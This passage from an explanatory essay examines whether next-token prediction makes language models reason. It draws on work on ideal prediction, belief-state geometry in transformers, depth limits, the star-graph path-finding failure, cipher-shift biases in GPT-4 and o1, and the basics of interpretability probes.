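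After that, each improvement in the loss is tiny. Gwern compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" with the same sentence containing "she". Any reader would notice the mistake, but guessing the pronoun at random adds only 1 bit to the model's loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the full 73-character example. Errors such as calling a character alive and then, ten sentences later, dead add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern estimates that people score about 0.7 bits per character on the same task, and argues that the remaining gap between models and people consists of causality, common sense, logic and other people's motives. Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

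This argument had never convinced Gwern, because it might take more text than exists for such faint signals to train anything, or the network might spend all its capacity on memorising facts. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The argument from ideal prediction had not been enough without this evidence from a trained model.

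### Predicting can be harder than writing

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever disputed the natural assumption that a model trained on human writing can at best become as clever as the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has argued against it in more detail. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Someone can write such a line by choosing 53 and 61, multiplying them, and putting the result, 3,233, first. But a model predicting the line from left to right is given 3,233 and has to find its factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can write the line in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the primes from their product.

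Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Researchers learn their results by doing an experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate those results from the paper's description of the method. People make slips in arithmetic without knowing they are about to, but predicting a slip requires knowing something about how they go wrong. Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the task limits a predictor to the level of the writer. But the difficulty of predicting text perfectly tells us little about what a model learns from attempting it.

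One reader replied to him with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a player can win a third of the games without breaking it, by choosing moves at random.

### What the best possible predictor must get right

We can make the claim about ideal prediction exact. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in a given context, and q(x) the probability that the model assigns to it. The model's expected loss in that context, also called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

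−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Suppose the word after "She poured a cup of" is "tea" 75 per cent of the time and "coffee" 25 per cent. The entropy is then about 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so its divergence is about 0.19 bits.

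Training cannot change the entropy, because that depends only on the text. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a predictor with the lowest possible average loss must match them in every context that occurs. If people usually finish a certain kind of calculation correctly, the true probabilities favour the correct answer, so the best predictor's probabilities must too. That predictor has to use every pattern in the text that affects the next token, including those that exist because the writers were reasoning.

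A lookup table can also meet this requirement, as one did for an artificial grammar in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. But no table could cover everything people might write, so a network of realistic size that matched the true probabilities everywhere would need general procedures for much of that text. It is therefore reasonable to infer something like reasoning from optimal prediction.

### Prediction as compression

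Sutskever also puts the argument in terms of compression, and the connection between prediction and compression is mathematically exact. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, with lengths equal to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The sender then transmits a number inside the final segment. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final segment has a length of 1/16, and specifying a number inside it takes about 4 binary digits, plus a small overhead for the whole message. The receiver uses the same model to make the same divisions and reads off the tokens.

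A token to which the model assigns probability q takes up −log₂ q bits when compressed, which is exactly its loss. The length of the compressed file is the total loss over all the tokens, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Sutskever thinks that to compress text really well, a network "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". His early evidence came from a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, although OpenAI had not trained the network to do this.

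However, the loss does not count the size of the model. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a predictor that treats the 199 possible answers as equally likely needs about 7.6 bits for each sum, or some 76,000 bits in all. A predictor that can add needs almost none, as does one that has stored every answer. If the sender also had to transmit the model with the file, a short addition program would easily beat the table of stored answers. Gwern replies that the internet contains far too many instances of arithmetic to memorise, so a part of the network that memorised them would become enormous and lose out to one that adds. This argument is plausible only if enough of the sums are long.

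### Do transformers keep track of what they cannot see?

The theory of optimal prediction leads to a more specific claim that researchers can test. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated text from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. The predictor receives only the tokens, so to predict well it has to estimate which state the process is in.

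Their simplest illustration emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose we start reading at an unknown point and see a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the first is twice as likely. We should therefore think it 2/3 likely that a random digit comes next and 1/3 likely that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random digit, so the next token is certain to be 0. These probabilities over the hidden states are called a belief state, and each new token updates it by Bayes' theorem:

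new belief in state j = Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(token and move to j | state i) / P(token)

Belief states contain more than the next token's probabilities. After "01" and after "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that digit is 0, the sequences become "010", which is always followed by 0, and "100", which is always followed by 1. A predictor that stored only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish these cases, though it needs to one step later. For a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward from token to token, optimal prediction provably requires keeping such differences. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier tokens.

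They therefore trained small transformers and examined their internal vectors. In one process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. A linear map from the transformer's 64-number vectors to the triangle reproduced this fractal, which emerged gradually over training. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a point at the centre.

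A second process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched those between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So training on next-token prediction had produced a representation that contained more than next-token probabilities. However, this representation was spread over several layers, and the researchers could recover it only by combining them.

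These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the experiment showed what the networks represented but not how they computed it. A network can also predict perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that does this for the second process. Researchers therefore needed an experiment to learn that gradient descent arrives at the linear representation.

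Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, then examined the computation. Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the last, but attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. In their one-layer transformers, attention started from the belief one would have without any context and added a separate correction for each token. In one network, a token's weight shrank by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. The output of attention formed a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs, and the feedforward layer then brought it close to them. The network therefore approximated Bayesian updating in a way that suited its architecture. By the working definition, this is a doubtful case of reasoning, because the network mostly adds up independent pieces of evidence instead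 of taking steps that each use the one before.

The same ideas now have some support in full-sized language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which the researchers had designed themselves. The models had no further training, so they had to infer each process from the prompt. Linear maps recovered the belief states from the models' vectors with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state encoded in the vectors with one from a different sequence, the predictions shifted to match the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This suggests that the models use the representation to make their predictions.

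Balcells and colleagues call the models' predictions near-optimal, which seems generous. After thousands of letters, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. On several processes, the smallest model did no better than a method that uses only the last letter. Their measurements suggest that the models' vectors often contain more information about the process than the final predictions use. They also selected processes with low entropy and distinctive patterns of belief, so they cannot say whether the result holds for others.

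### A saving of 0.0005 bits

On ordinary text, no real model reaches the optimum that these arguments describe. Yudkowsky's list of primes shows this, because any model that cannot factor the products has a loss above the minimum. Even in simple artificial worlds, training may produce a suboptimal model for a while. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes running side by side. Tracking all the combinations would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. When the processes were independent, separate tracking predicted just as well, and the transformers learned it. They also learned it first when the processes affected one another, even though it made their predictions worse, and they moved away from it only gradually.

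Some arithmetic shows how little a model may lose by falling short. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires several steps of inference, and that carrying them out saves 5 bits on that token, for example by raising the probability of the right answer from 1/64 to 1/2. The average saving is

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 bits per token.

If the average loss is 2 bits per token, an ability to make an inference that saves 0.0005 bits per token improves the loss by 0.025 per cent. A model without the ability can therefore have an excellent loss. It could even match the loss of a model that has the ability if it predicted slightly better which adjectives go with which nouns, and so saved 0.005 bits on one token in ten.

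A small gain in prediction can also hide a large gain in ability, so a barely changed loss is not a good reason to dismiss a model. On an exam made up entirely of such questions, with answers drawn from the models' own probabilities, the model with the ability would get half of them right and the other about one in 64. The two losses alone, 2.0000 and 1.9995, would give no reason to expect this difference.

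Such tokens could still affect training even though the average is small. A trillion tokens of text would contain 100 million of them, and each would produce a large error for the training algorithm to correct. The model would learn the procedure from these errors only if gradient descent could find it in small steps, which we can't infer from the average.

Gwern argues from the small size of these savings that "the last bits are deepest", and expects larger models to reach them. The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* raises the possibility that most of the abilities people care about come only with a final reduction in loss, one so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. A model could then improve for years without acquiring them. Nobody knows exactly what the minimum loss is, so we can't settle the matter by checking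 how close a model is to it. Gwern quotes a 1951 estimate, based on people guessing upcoming letters, that ranges from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The width of that range is more than a thousand times the saving in the example.

### The "token prediction as human intelligence" fallacy

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024) lists six fallacies behind proposals to replace human participants in psychology experiments with language models. The first, "token prediction as human intelligence", is treating a model's success at predicting text as a sign that it has human-like intelligence. Lin grants that next-token training, together with later stages, lets models do tasks once thought to require human intelligence. But human intelligence also grew out of evolution, a body and a social life. In Lin's example,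 a model trained only on text in simplified Chinese characters may well complete "Mao Zedong was" more favourably than one trained only on English. Lin takes this to show that the answer reflects the distribution of the training text rather than an opinion.

This is a sound warning to psychologists, because a model that predicts what people say in a survey need not arrive at its answers as they do. But the warning is narrower than it may appear, since a system could reason differently from humans. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that their small transformer had learned clock arithmetic that works on new pairs of numbers, although children don't learn to add that way.

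Lin also says that language models "have no minds" because at their core they are autoregressive statistical models. This repeats the argument from the objective, though Lin had just warned against drawing conclusions from successful prediction. Lin's other reason, that the models have never seen or felt anything, may matter for knowing what pink looks like, but not for working out that Gilfred the squirgle is splonky. Lin infers too much from the fact that a model is a predictor, while Sutskever and Gwern infer too much from how well it predicts. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token may or may not be able to make the inference that one token in 10,000 requires, and finding out requires testing that model.

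## What do the architecture and the training task rule out or make harder?

Theorists can prove some limits on a language model before anyone trains it. A transformer passes every prompt through the same number of blocks, which limits how much it can compute before it produces a token. Critics have also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes token by token, and that teacher forcing keeps a model from learning to plan. Unlike the argument from the objective, each of these arguments is about a specific obstacle.

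### How much can a transformer work out in one pass?

Writing one token at a time does not exclude any kind of text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | prompt) = P(r₁ | prompt) × P(r₂ | prompt, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The same rule works for larger pieces. Suppose 20 per cent of the proofs of a theorem begin with the same line, half of those share a second line, and 60 per cent of those end with the same third line. That three-line proof then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. A next-token predictor with exactly the right probabilities would reproduce any distribution of texts, including the writings of a flawless logician. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider this perhaps the most tempting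 defence of next-token prediction. But the rule guarantees only that such a predictor exists, not that a network can compute it. For example, an exact predictor exists for Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, but nobody knows a practical way to run it.

A transformer with a fixed number of blocks is limited in what it can compute in a single pass. A longer prompt gives it more positions to process, but it processes them all at once, so it gets no more steps in which one result can feed into the next. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in a single pass such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input, provided the number of gates doesn't grow too fast.

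One task this might rule out is tracking a ball under one of five cups. The prompt lists swaps between cups, and the model must say where the ball ends up. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. Most computer scientists believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can find the ball for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do it in a single pass either. The limit comes from the architecture, so it would also apply to a transformer trained on something other than text.

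The theorem assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real networks do, and that the list can grow without end while the number of blocks stays the same. It rules nothing out for a list of fixed length. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps and twenty would cover more than a million, so if each round took two blocks, 40 blocks would be enough for any list a user is likely to type. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. For example, a single pass would probably run out of depth much sooner on a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate depends on the outputs of earlier ones.

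A chain of thought removes most of this limit. The model can write down where the ball is after each swap, and since every written token leads to another pass through the network, no pass has to handle more than one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the problem. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If it grows as a polynomial, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which includes most of what people consider practical computation.

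These results concern what an idealised, error-free transformer could compute with suitable weights, not whether training would find those weights. Eran Malach proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) that even a next-token predictor far simpler than a transformer can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently, as long as the training text spells out the intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan summarise this line of work as showing that some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks become learnable when the text supplies each step before the answer. Worked examples in a textbook include these steps, but ordinary writing often omits some of them, and a table of answers omits them all.

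The depth limit still gives sceptics some support. If a model immediately answers a problem that needs more successive steps than its blocks can carry out, it must have remembered the answer, guessed it or found a shortcut. The limit gives sceptics much less support when a model writes out its steps, though those steps may not be what produced the answer.

### Do errors compound as a model writes?

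Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in lectures that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability ε of being an error, and the errors are independent, then

P(no error in n tokens) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the probability that a 200-token answer has no errors is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so about 87 per cent of such answers contain an error. At 1,000 tokens, only about one answer in 23,000 would have no errors.

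Bachmann and Nagarajan trace versions of this argument to earlier work on systems that learn by imitating an expert. A mistake can also put such a system in a situation its training didn't cover, where it may perform worse. For example, a car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver may drift toward the kerb, into a position that never occurs in the recordings, and then steer even worse. Teacher forcing creates a similar risk because the model sees only the true earlier tokens during pre-training. After its first mistake in generating text, it has to continue from a text unlike those it learned from, and its error rate may rise.

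The arithmetic is correct, but the formula describes most writing poorly. It assumes that only one response is right. That is nearly true of a long multiplication, but a letter or an essay could be worded in thousands of acceptable ways. The formula also assumes that every token carries the same risk. If 195 of the 200 tokens are practically certain to be right and the other five each carry a 1 per cent risk, the probability of an error is about 5 per cent, not 87.

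The formula also leaves out correction. A model can't delete a token it has already produced, but it can write "that's wrong" and try again, and an external program can check each step and ask for another attempt. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one wrong 10 per cent of the time. Without checks, it gets the whole solution right about 35 per cent of the time. If a check catches 90 per cent of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the model repeat any step it rejects, the risk of an undetected error falls to about 1.1 per cent per step, and the model gets the whole solution right about 90 per cent of the time.

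How well this works depends on the check, and models may not be good at checking their own work. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined cases where a model changed its approach partway through its written reasoning. Only about 6 to 8 per cent of samples contained such a change, and 2.57 per cent of those were correct, against 16.44 per cent of the rest. The study concludes that these changes are generally harmful, but the figures don't quite establish that, because a model may be more likely to change its approach on problems it was going to get wrong anyway. They are still evidence against assuming that a model will usually notice its own errors and recover.

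Bachmann and Nagarajan object that compounding errors affect only how a model carries out a plan. A model might learn an excellent plan and still make an error somewhere in 200 tokens. They think a more serious failure can happen during training, if the model doesn't learn a good plan at all.

### What the model learns from a star-shaped graph

To isolate this failure, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task that looks easy. The graph is a star, with several arms extending from a central start node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal.

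Suppose a star has two arms, 10 → 4 → 31 → 8 → 22 and 10 → 17 → 6 → 40 → 13. The prompt lists the eight connections in jumbled order and gives 10 as the start and 22 as the goal. The correct answer is "10, 4, 31, 8, 22". The only real choice is whether to go to 4 or 17 after the start. A model could follow both arms to see which reaches 22, but working backward is simpler because only 8 leads to 22, only 31 leads to 8, and only 4 leads to 31. The model can do this internally and then write the path forward.

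Under teacher forcing, the model is given the true earlier nodes when it predicts each node. When it predicts 31, its input already includes 4, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 4 and copy the other end. The same trick works for 8 and 22. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The trick doesn't work for the first node after the start, because two connections begin with 10.

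The shortcut is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, only the loss on the first node can still train it to work backward, which is hard to learn from one token. In the example, the model has to make three look-ups to get from 22 to 4. With ten possible operations at each step, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a combination with two correct operations out of three would generally do no better than one with none, so gradient descent couldn't use the loss to tell whether it was getting closer. An arm of 20 nodes needs 18 look-ups, which makes 10¹⁸ combinations. (As Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, the search would be much shorter if the network tended to repeat the same operation, which is correct here.) The shortcut alone also achieves a fairly low loss. A model that gives 4 and 17 a probability of one half each has a loss of 1 bit on that node and zero on the next three,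 an average of 0.25 bits.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 examples of each kind of graph. Two were transformers, one of them a pre-trained GPT-2, and the third was Mamba, which has a different architecture. They then tested each network on new graphs of exactly the same shape. The standard models had learned to answer the training examples perfectly for nearly every kind of graph, but on the new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random.

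To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen neighbor of the start node as the first step. Except on the graphs with 20 arms, the models then followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

They then changed the training in two ways. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the visible part of the answer with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In reversed training, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the path from the goal back to the start. The results for the larger transformer, GPT-2 Large, were as follows.

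| Arms | Nodes on each path | Standard training | Teacherless training | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With teacherless training, the same transformer could compute the entire path on the smaller graphs before writing any of it, so the architecture was not the obstacle, at least on those graphs. During this training it became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it was working backward. But teacherless training was also much harder. It failed on the two larger graphs, and networks trained from scratch failed on almost every graph.

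Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the failure on next-token prediction during training. The reversed results suggest a narrower diagnosis, because reversed training also used next-token prediction, with the same loss and teacher forcing. The models failed when they had to write the hardest token of the answer first. Models trained to predict only the first node, with no earlier part of the answer to copy from, also failed.

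They also say that this failure, unlike compounding errors, can't be repaired after training. That seems too strong for the star graph. The models could follow any arm to its end almost perfectly, so a program could make a model try each arm in turn and keep the one that reached the goal. Their main point would still hold, because the model alone would not have learned to look ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to writing fiction. A novelist may decide early that a traitor is really a double agent, then write the betrayal first and the explanation much later. A model that predicts the explanation after seeing the betrayal may never learn that the explanation had to be planned first. It might then write arbitrary twists and improvise explanations for them. They did not test this conjecture on stories or on very large models.

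### Training that makes the same task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary transformers can learn the star-graph task after all. He used small eight-block transformers and gave them new examples throughout training so that they couldn't memorise a fixed set. With standard training they still failed, even on a star with only nine nodes. He then tried a series of changes, most of which kept both teacher forcing and next-token prediction.

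One change was to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens during training. Without the 4, the model can't look up the connection from 4 to 31, so it has to work back from the goal. Another was to train on branching trees and test on simple stars. Frydenlund also trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes at each step instead of only predicting the next one. This worked better than his other methods for predicting several tokens ahead, though it departs from ordinary next-token prediction. Training on arms of different lengths also helped.

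In the smallest and most revealing change, Frydenlund let the question name any node on the arm, not only the last one. The model needs one look-up to find 4 if the question names 31, two if it names 8, and three if it names 22. It can therefore learn the easy cases first and extend them one step at a time, which the original task prevents because it always requires the full chain. Models learned this version even though the shortcut was still available. Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only cause of the failure, and that models need training examples that break the task into smaller parts. He calls the original problem "supervision adulteration" because the extra information in the visible answer spoils the examples that could have taught those parts.

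He also doubts that the task is hard because it requires planning. In one experiment, the models first had to write a list matching each arm's first node with its last. They could identify the first and last nodes but usually failed to match them, even though matching only requires following connections, not making a choice. They learned the full task in just 4 of 80 runs.

None of the methods kept working as the arms became longer and more numerous. Results also depended on details unrelated to planning. When Frydenlund used a setup close to the original, with a fixed set of examples and many more possible node labels, varying the named node succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. He says he can't explain why models need the task broken into parts, and he warns against using such graphs as a stand-in for search problems in natural language.

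His results show that next-token training can teach a transformer this kind of look-ahead. They don't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that the way this training works can make it fail completely on a problem with a simple solution. Ordinary text may cause less trouble than their graphs, because it contains short arguments as well as long ones, and some that state the conclusion first. Looking inside large models is a more direct way to study how much they plan.

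### Embers of autoregression

The counting and cipher results described earlier, in which the training task left traces in GPT-4's answers, come from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

The main prediction, that models do better when the right answer is common text, follows from Bayes' theorem. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to two factors:

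P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the input fits a proposed output, and the second measures how common that output is in general. Suppose a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, contains the word "pbqr", which decodes to "code". A model that applied the cipher perfectly would give "come" no chance, because "come" becomes "pbzr". But suppose the model is slightly uncertain about individual letters and rates the input as fitting "code" nine times as well as "come". If the sentence begins "Well, if they don't", then "come" might be fifty times as common there as "code", and the model would favour "come" by more than five to one. McCoy and colleagues included this sentence in a set of altered sentences, and both models restored the likelier word more often than they gave the correct one. The researchers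 don't claim that a model multiplies these factors, only that it should behave as if it did.

They made three sets of sentences. The probable ones came from a news site. For the middle set they replaced some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar, and for the improbable set they shuffled most of the words of the middle set. Every task has a simple procedure that works equally well for all three. A person who can reverse the order of the words in a sensible sentence can do the same with nonsense. GPT-4's accuracy varied greatly nonetheless:

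| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form a word from the first letters of a list | 76% | 67% |

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that the models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 got 76 per cent of acronyms right when it had to join the first letters of the words in a list, but 3 per cent when it had to join the second letters. It sorted words in alphabetical order with 80 per cent accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32 per cent. It could often multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never succeeded in multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

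The most striking result was on shift ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of one letter and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the ones people write about online. With a rarer shift of ten, the model sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the decoded message, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. By the working definition of reasoning, this is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not using a general procedure for shift ciphers when it answered directly, because a procedure that worked for shifts of one and three would also work for two.

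The models read tokens, not letters, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether they knew how words are spelled. Both models scored above 99 per cent when asked to spell 1,000 words.

The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), predicts that some tasks are harder than others for LLMs, not that LLMs can't do them. The researchers mostly used simple prompts without a chain of thought, and they expected other prompts to raise the scores. Simple prompts are reasonable for a comparison, but the resulting 2 per cent can't be used to estimate the best GPT-4 could do.

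The name of the effect may also overstate the role of autoregression. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training data and the statistical nature of neural networks as well as from the task. A network trained to fill in hidden words in the same text would also be trained on far more rot-13 than rot-2, so it would probably have a similar weakness. The findings support predicting a model's weaknesses from the whole training problem, including the text, more than from next-token prediction alone.

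### From GPT-4 to o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought. This made o1 a good test of whether the effects of next-token prediction would persist after training aimed at reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks.

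On rot-13 messages, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Its worst result was about as good as GPT-4's best, but the gap between probable and improbable answers was no smaller than GPT-4's. Similar gaps appeared in the other three tasks the researchers used for this comparison.

The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent. Near-perfect scores on both versions of a task can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well for probable sentences but did worse with 12 when the sentences were less probable.

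OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users but reported how many tokens each one contained, which gave McCoy and colleagues another measure of difficulty. The model usually wrote more before giving an improbable answer than before a probable one. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, despite getting almost all of both right. A general procedure should take about equally long on either task, but a difference in speed doesn't necessarily mean that the ability is missing. People who know the alphabet also recite it more slowly backward than forward.

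The researchers suggest that probability could influence the tokens o1 writes in its chain of thought, or how o1 chooses between possible lines of reasoning if it rates likelier answers as more plausible. They could not test either idea because they could not see the chains. They also suggest that a model could use an ordinary program for such tasks, which would avoid the effect.

More recent work finds traces of the same preferences, mostly in models smaller or older than today's best. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did well on the common shifts and worse on the rest. The method it describes for writing better instructions helped most with the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how a model approaches the task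 without guidance.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested for the preference directly. They gave three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would give each of the 26 possibilities a probability of about 3.8 per cent. All three models consistently favoured some shifts over others, and each had its own pattern. The test measures these preferences, not how accurately the models decode a real message. These studies leave open how strong the effect remains in the leading models of 2026.

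### How a training objective can be evidence

McCoy and colleagues compare their method to one that biologists use. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later, so a biologist would expect them to have a good memory for places. In experiments, the nutcrackers did better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. Knowing the problem the birds had to solve helped researchers decide what to test and which result to expect. It did not explain how a nutcracker remembers, and the prediction could have been wrong.

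Researchers can also combine the training objective with facts about the training text to predict which tasks will be harder for a model. In a large sample of web pages, alphabetical order was mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, whereas ascending and descending numerical order were mentioned about equally often. If frequency affects accuracy, reversing the order should reduce GPT-4's accuracy more for words than for numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 per cent accuracy in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. It sorted words with 80 per cent accuracy in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse.

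Such a prediction is about where a model will be weak. It can't establish whether the model reasons, because models that start from the same objective can perform very differently. GPT-4 began with next-token prediction, and o1 very probably did too, yet GPT-4 formed 3 per cent of the second-letter acronyms correctly and o1 formed 99.9 per cent. Their shared objective can't explain this difference, which may come from the later training, the chain of thought or something else.

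The prediction is most useful for choosing a test. A model that decodes a familiar sentence in rot-13 may have a general method, or it may be relying on having seen a lot of rot-13 and guessing the likely words. To tell these apart, an examiner could use a shift of two and a sentence that nobody is likely to write.

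## What have researchers found inside trained models?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches its answers, which a test such as a cipher with a shift of two can't show. Nanda and colleagues used this approach to work out how the small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. Researchers have also applied it to language models, which are vastly larger. They have found models that go through intermediate steps before writing a word and models that get right answers from a collection of narrow rules, and sometimes one model does both on the same question.

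### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers call the vector that a transformer holds for a token, at any point in its stack of blocks, an activation. To find out whether activations contain a piece of information, they can train a probe, a small classifier separate from the network. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a passage is in Spanish. They run thousands of passages through the model, save an activation h from each, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

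P(Spanish) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the Spanish passages and low for the rest. If the probe also sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain the information.

Even if a probe can find information inside a network, the network may not use it. A complex probe may also work out the answer itself from the words, so careful researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

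In an intervention, researchers alter an activation and let the rest of the network run on from there. The simplest kind adds a direction v that stands for some concept:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also replace one concept with another. If the output then changes in the specific way they predicted, later parts of the network must have been using what they changed.

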